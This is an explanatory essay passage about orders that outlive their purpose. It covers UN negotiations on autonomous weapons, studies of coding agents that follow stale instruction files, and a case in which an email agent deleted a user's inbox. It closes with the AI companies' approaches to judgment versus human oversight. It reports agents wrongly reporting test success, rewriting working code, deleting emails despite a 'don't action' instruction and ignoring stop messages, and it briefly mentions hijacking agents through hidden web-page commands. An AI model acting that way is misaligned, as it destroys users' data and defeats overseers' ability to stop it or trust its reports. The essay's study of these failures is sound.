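Autonomous weapons resemble the outpost computer more than mines do, because they choose their targets. Government experts have been negotiating about them under the same UN convention. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still meets this definition if a person set the target parameters beforehand, so the exemption for Kalandans wouldn't exclude Losira's defense.

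The draft proposes that states limit how long such a weapon may operate, where, against what kinds of target and how many times it may attack. Unlike the 1996 Protocol, it doesn't give a number of days. It also proposes that states make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it automatically. The "or" would let a state rely on remote deactivation alone, which wouldn't work if, as with the Kalandans, nobody was left to do it.

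The time limit may not have survived the last round of negotiation. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph that still listed the ability to deactivate the weapon and restrictions on time and space. The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September. Afterwards Austria complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair's summary of the result mentions human control and judgment but no limit on duration.

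On 21 November 2026, countries agreed to start working toward an international agreement on autonomous weapons. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most of them want it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant. A time limit on these weapons is still only a proposal, and it is vaguer than the rule for scattered mines.

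### Coding agents that follow outdated instructions

AI agents also follow outdated orders, usually with much less at stake. A coding agent uses a language model to edit and test software. At the start of each session, it reads an instruction file where developers explain how to run the tests, where the code is and how to make routine changes. These instructions go out of date when developers move the code and forget to update the file.

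*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do with such leftovers. The researchers took three stale instructions from real projects: a command for running tests, the location of a file, and a procedure for adding a component. Each had been correct until the developers moved the code, and each had survived at least two later edits of the instruction file. The researchers planted 22 small bugs and gave the agents only a bug report for each. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did every task several times with the instruction left stale, several times with it corrected, and several times with it deleted, for a total of 732 recorded runs.

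The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

| Instruction | Left stale | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents followed an outdated line when the task led them to it. Every fix in the first project ended with running the tests, so nearly every run used the old command. No task in the third project needed the file that had moved, so the wrong location did no harm. How often the agents followed the outdated procedure depended on the bug report. When the report was vague, both models went to the old folder in nearly every run. When it named the broken function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12, even though the report also gave Sonnet the correct location. Even with the procedure deleted, some agents guessed the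 old folder from the layout of the code.

The stale test command did little harm. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run with either version of the instruction. Sonnet needed about a third more steps with the stale command (7.8, versus 5.8 with the correct one). This was the only difference in effort that the researchers could detect in any of the three projects, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

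A less visible problem was that the old test command failed silently. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the repair ran no tests.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agent found the right one, typically within a few steps. But only 21 final reports mentioned the mismatch, and none suggested correcting the instruction. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent to need the outdated line would have had the same trouble. The task was to fix a bug, and nobody had asked the agents to maintain the file.

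The study differs greatly from the episode, and not only because no one died. A living person wanted each bug fixed, so the goal was never out of date. The outdated instructions were only about how to reach it, such as which folder to look in, and the agents used good judgment when the folder turned out to be missing. An agent also discovers that a folder is wrong as soon as it tries to open it, but Losira's order never produced an error, because killing a visitor works equally well whether or not any Kalandans are left. The study also covers only three instructions and two models from one company, so it can't show how often agents in general behave this way.

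### Noticing the conflict and obeying anyway

In a second experiment, agents saw no error message or other visible failure if they followed a stale instruction file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. When the agents had to add a feature, they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

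Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Of these systems, it most resembles the replicas, whose regret did not change what they did. OpenAI's Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how companies train their models, which learn to rank instructions above information returned by tools. An instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as tool output. Without this ranking, anyone could hijack an agent by hiding a command in a web page. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to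 91.4%.

It is less clear that the agents were wrong to obey the file. The researchers knew it was out of date because they had built the projects that way, but the agents could not know this. A team that had just decided to change its conventions would write the same line and want agents to follow it. Obeying the file and reporting the conflict is reasonable when somebody will read the report, but the replicas could report their doubts only to the people they had come to kill.

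### An agent that lost its instruction

Machines can cause trouble by dropping old instructions as well as by following them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had connected an email agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, although Yue had told it to ask for confirmation first. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

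According to a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more, and the instruction to wait was lost. Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

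Yue gave this explanation herself, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she might have missed one. If she did, the agent may still have had an instruction she meant to remove, in addition to losing one it needed.

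The outpost computer kept an order for thousands of years too long, while Yue's agent lost one within a single session. Losira's order activated a weapon, so forgetting it would have been safe. The agent's forgetting was harmful because Yue's order was meant to restrain it.

### Should the machine judge, or should people be able to stop it?

Designers could guard against an order outliving its purpose by letting the machine judge when the order no longer fits, or by making sure people can still stop the machine. AI companies want some of both.

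OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, gives models a good deal of room for judgment. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The models must still stay within OpenAI's boundaries and under human oversight.

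Under this approach, the outpost's computer would treat Losira's order as evidence of what she wanted, presumably to keep the planet safe for her people. Once her people were extinct, the order would no longer be evidence of what anyone wanted, and the computer could have stopped.

A machine that can drop its orders when the evidence changes may misjudge that evidence. The Kalandan computer might have stopped defending the outpost when the first supply ship was merely late. An invader would also have good reason to deceive such a machine with forged evidence, much as an attacker hides a command in a web page to redirect a coding agent.

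*Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, also relies on judgment. It mostly explains to the company's models why they should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially serious cases. But when a model's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which for now means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic reasons that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model with flawed values could be sure that its orders no longer applied, and people would need to be able to correct it.

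The UN draft also favors human control, proposing that an autonomous weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. This would prevent a weapon from expanding its mission on its own, but read strictly, it might also prevent the weapon from ending its mission on its own when the war is over.

Human control fails if the people who have it can't use it. Yue had the authority to stop her agent and knew what it was doing, but her messages had no effect until she reached the machine. The wrong person can also gain control, such as an invader who finds the switch. The Kalandans, by contrast, left nobody with the authority to stop their defense program.

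A time limit avoids part of this dilemma because it doesn't depend on the machine's judgment or a living commander. But Yue's case shows that not every order should have one. Permission to use force should expire unless someone renews it, while an instruction to hold back should stay in effect until someone lifts it. Under that rule, the outpost would have stopped killing long before Kirk arrived, and Yue's agent would have been barred from deleting anything until she told it to.
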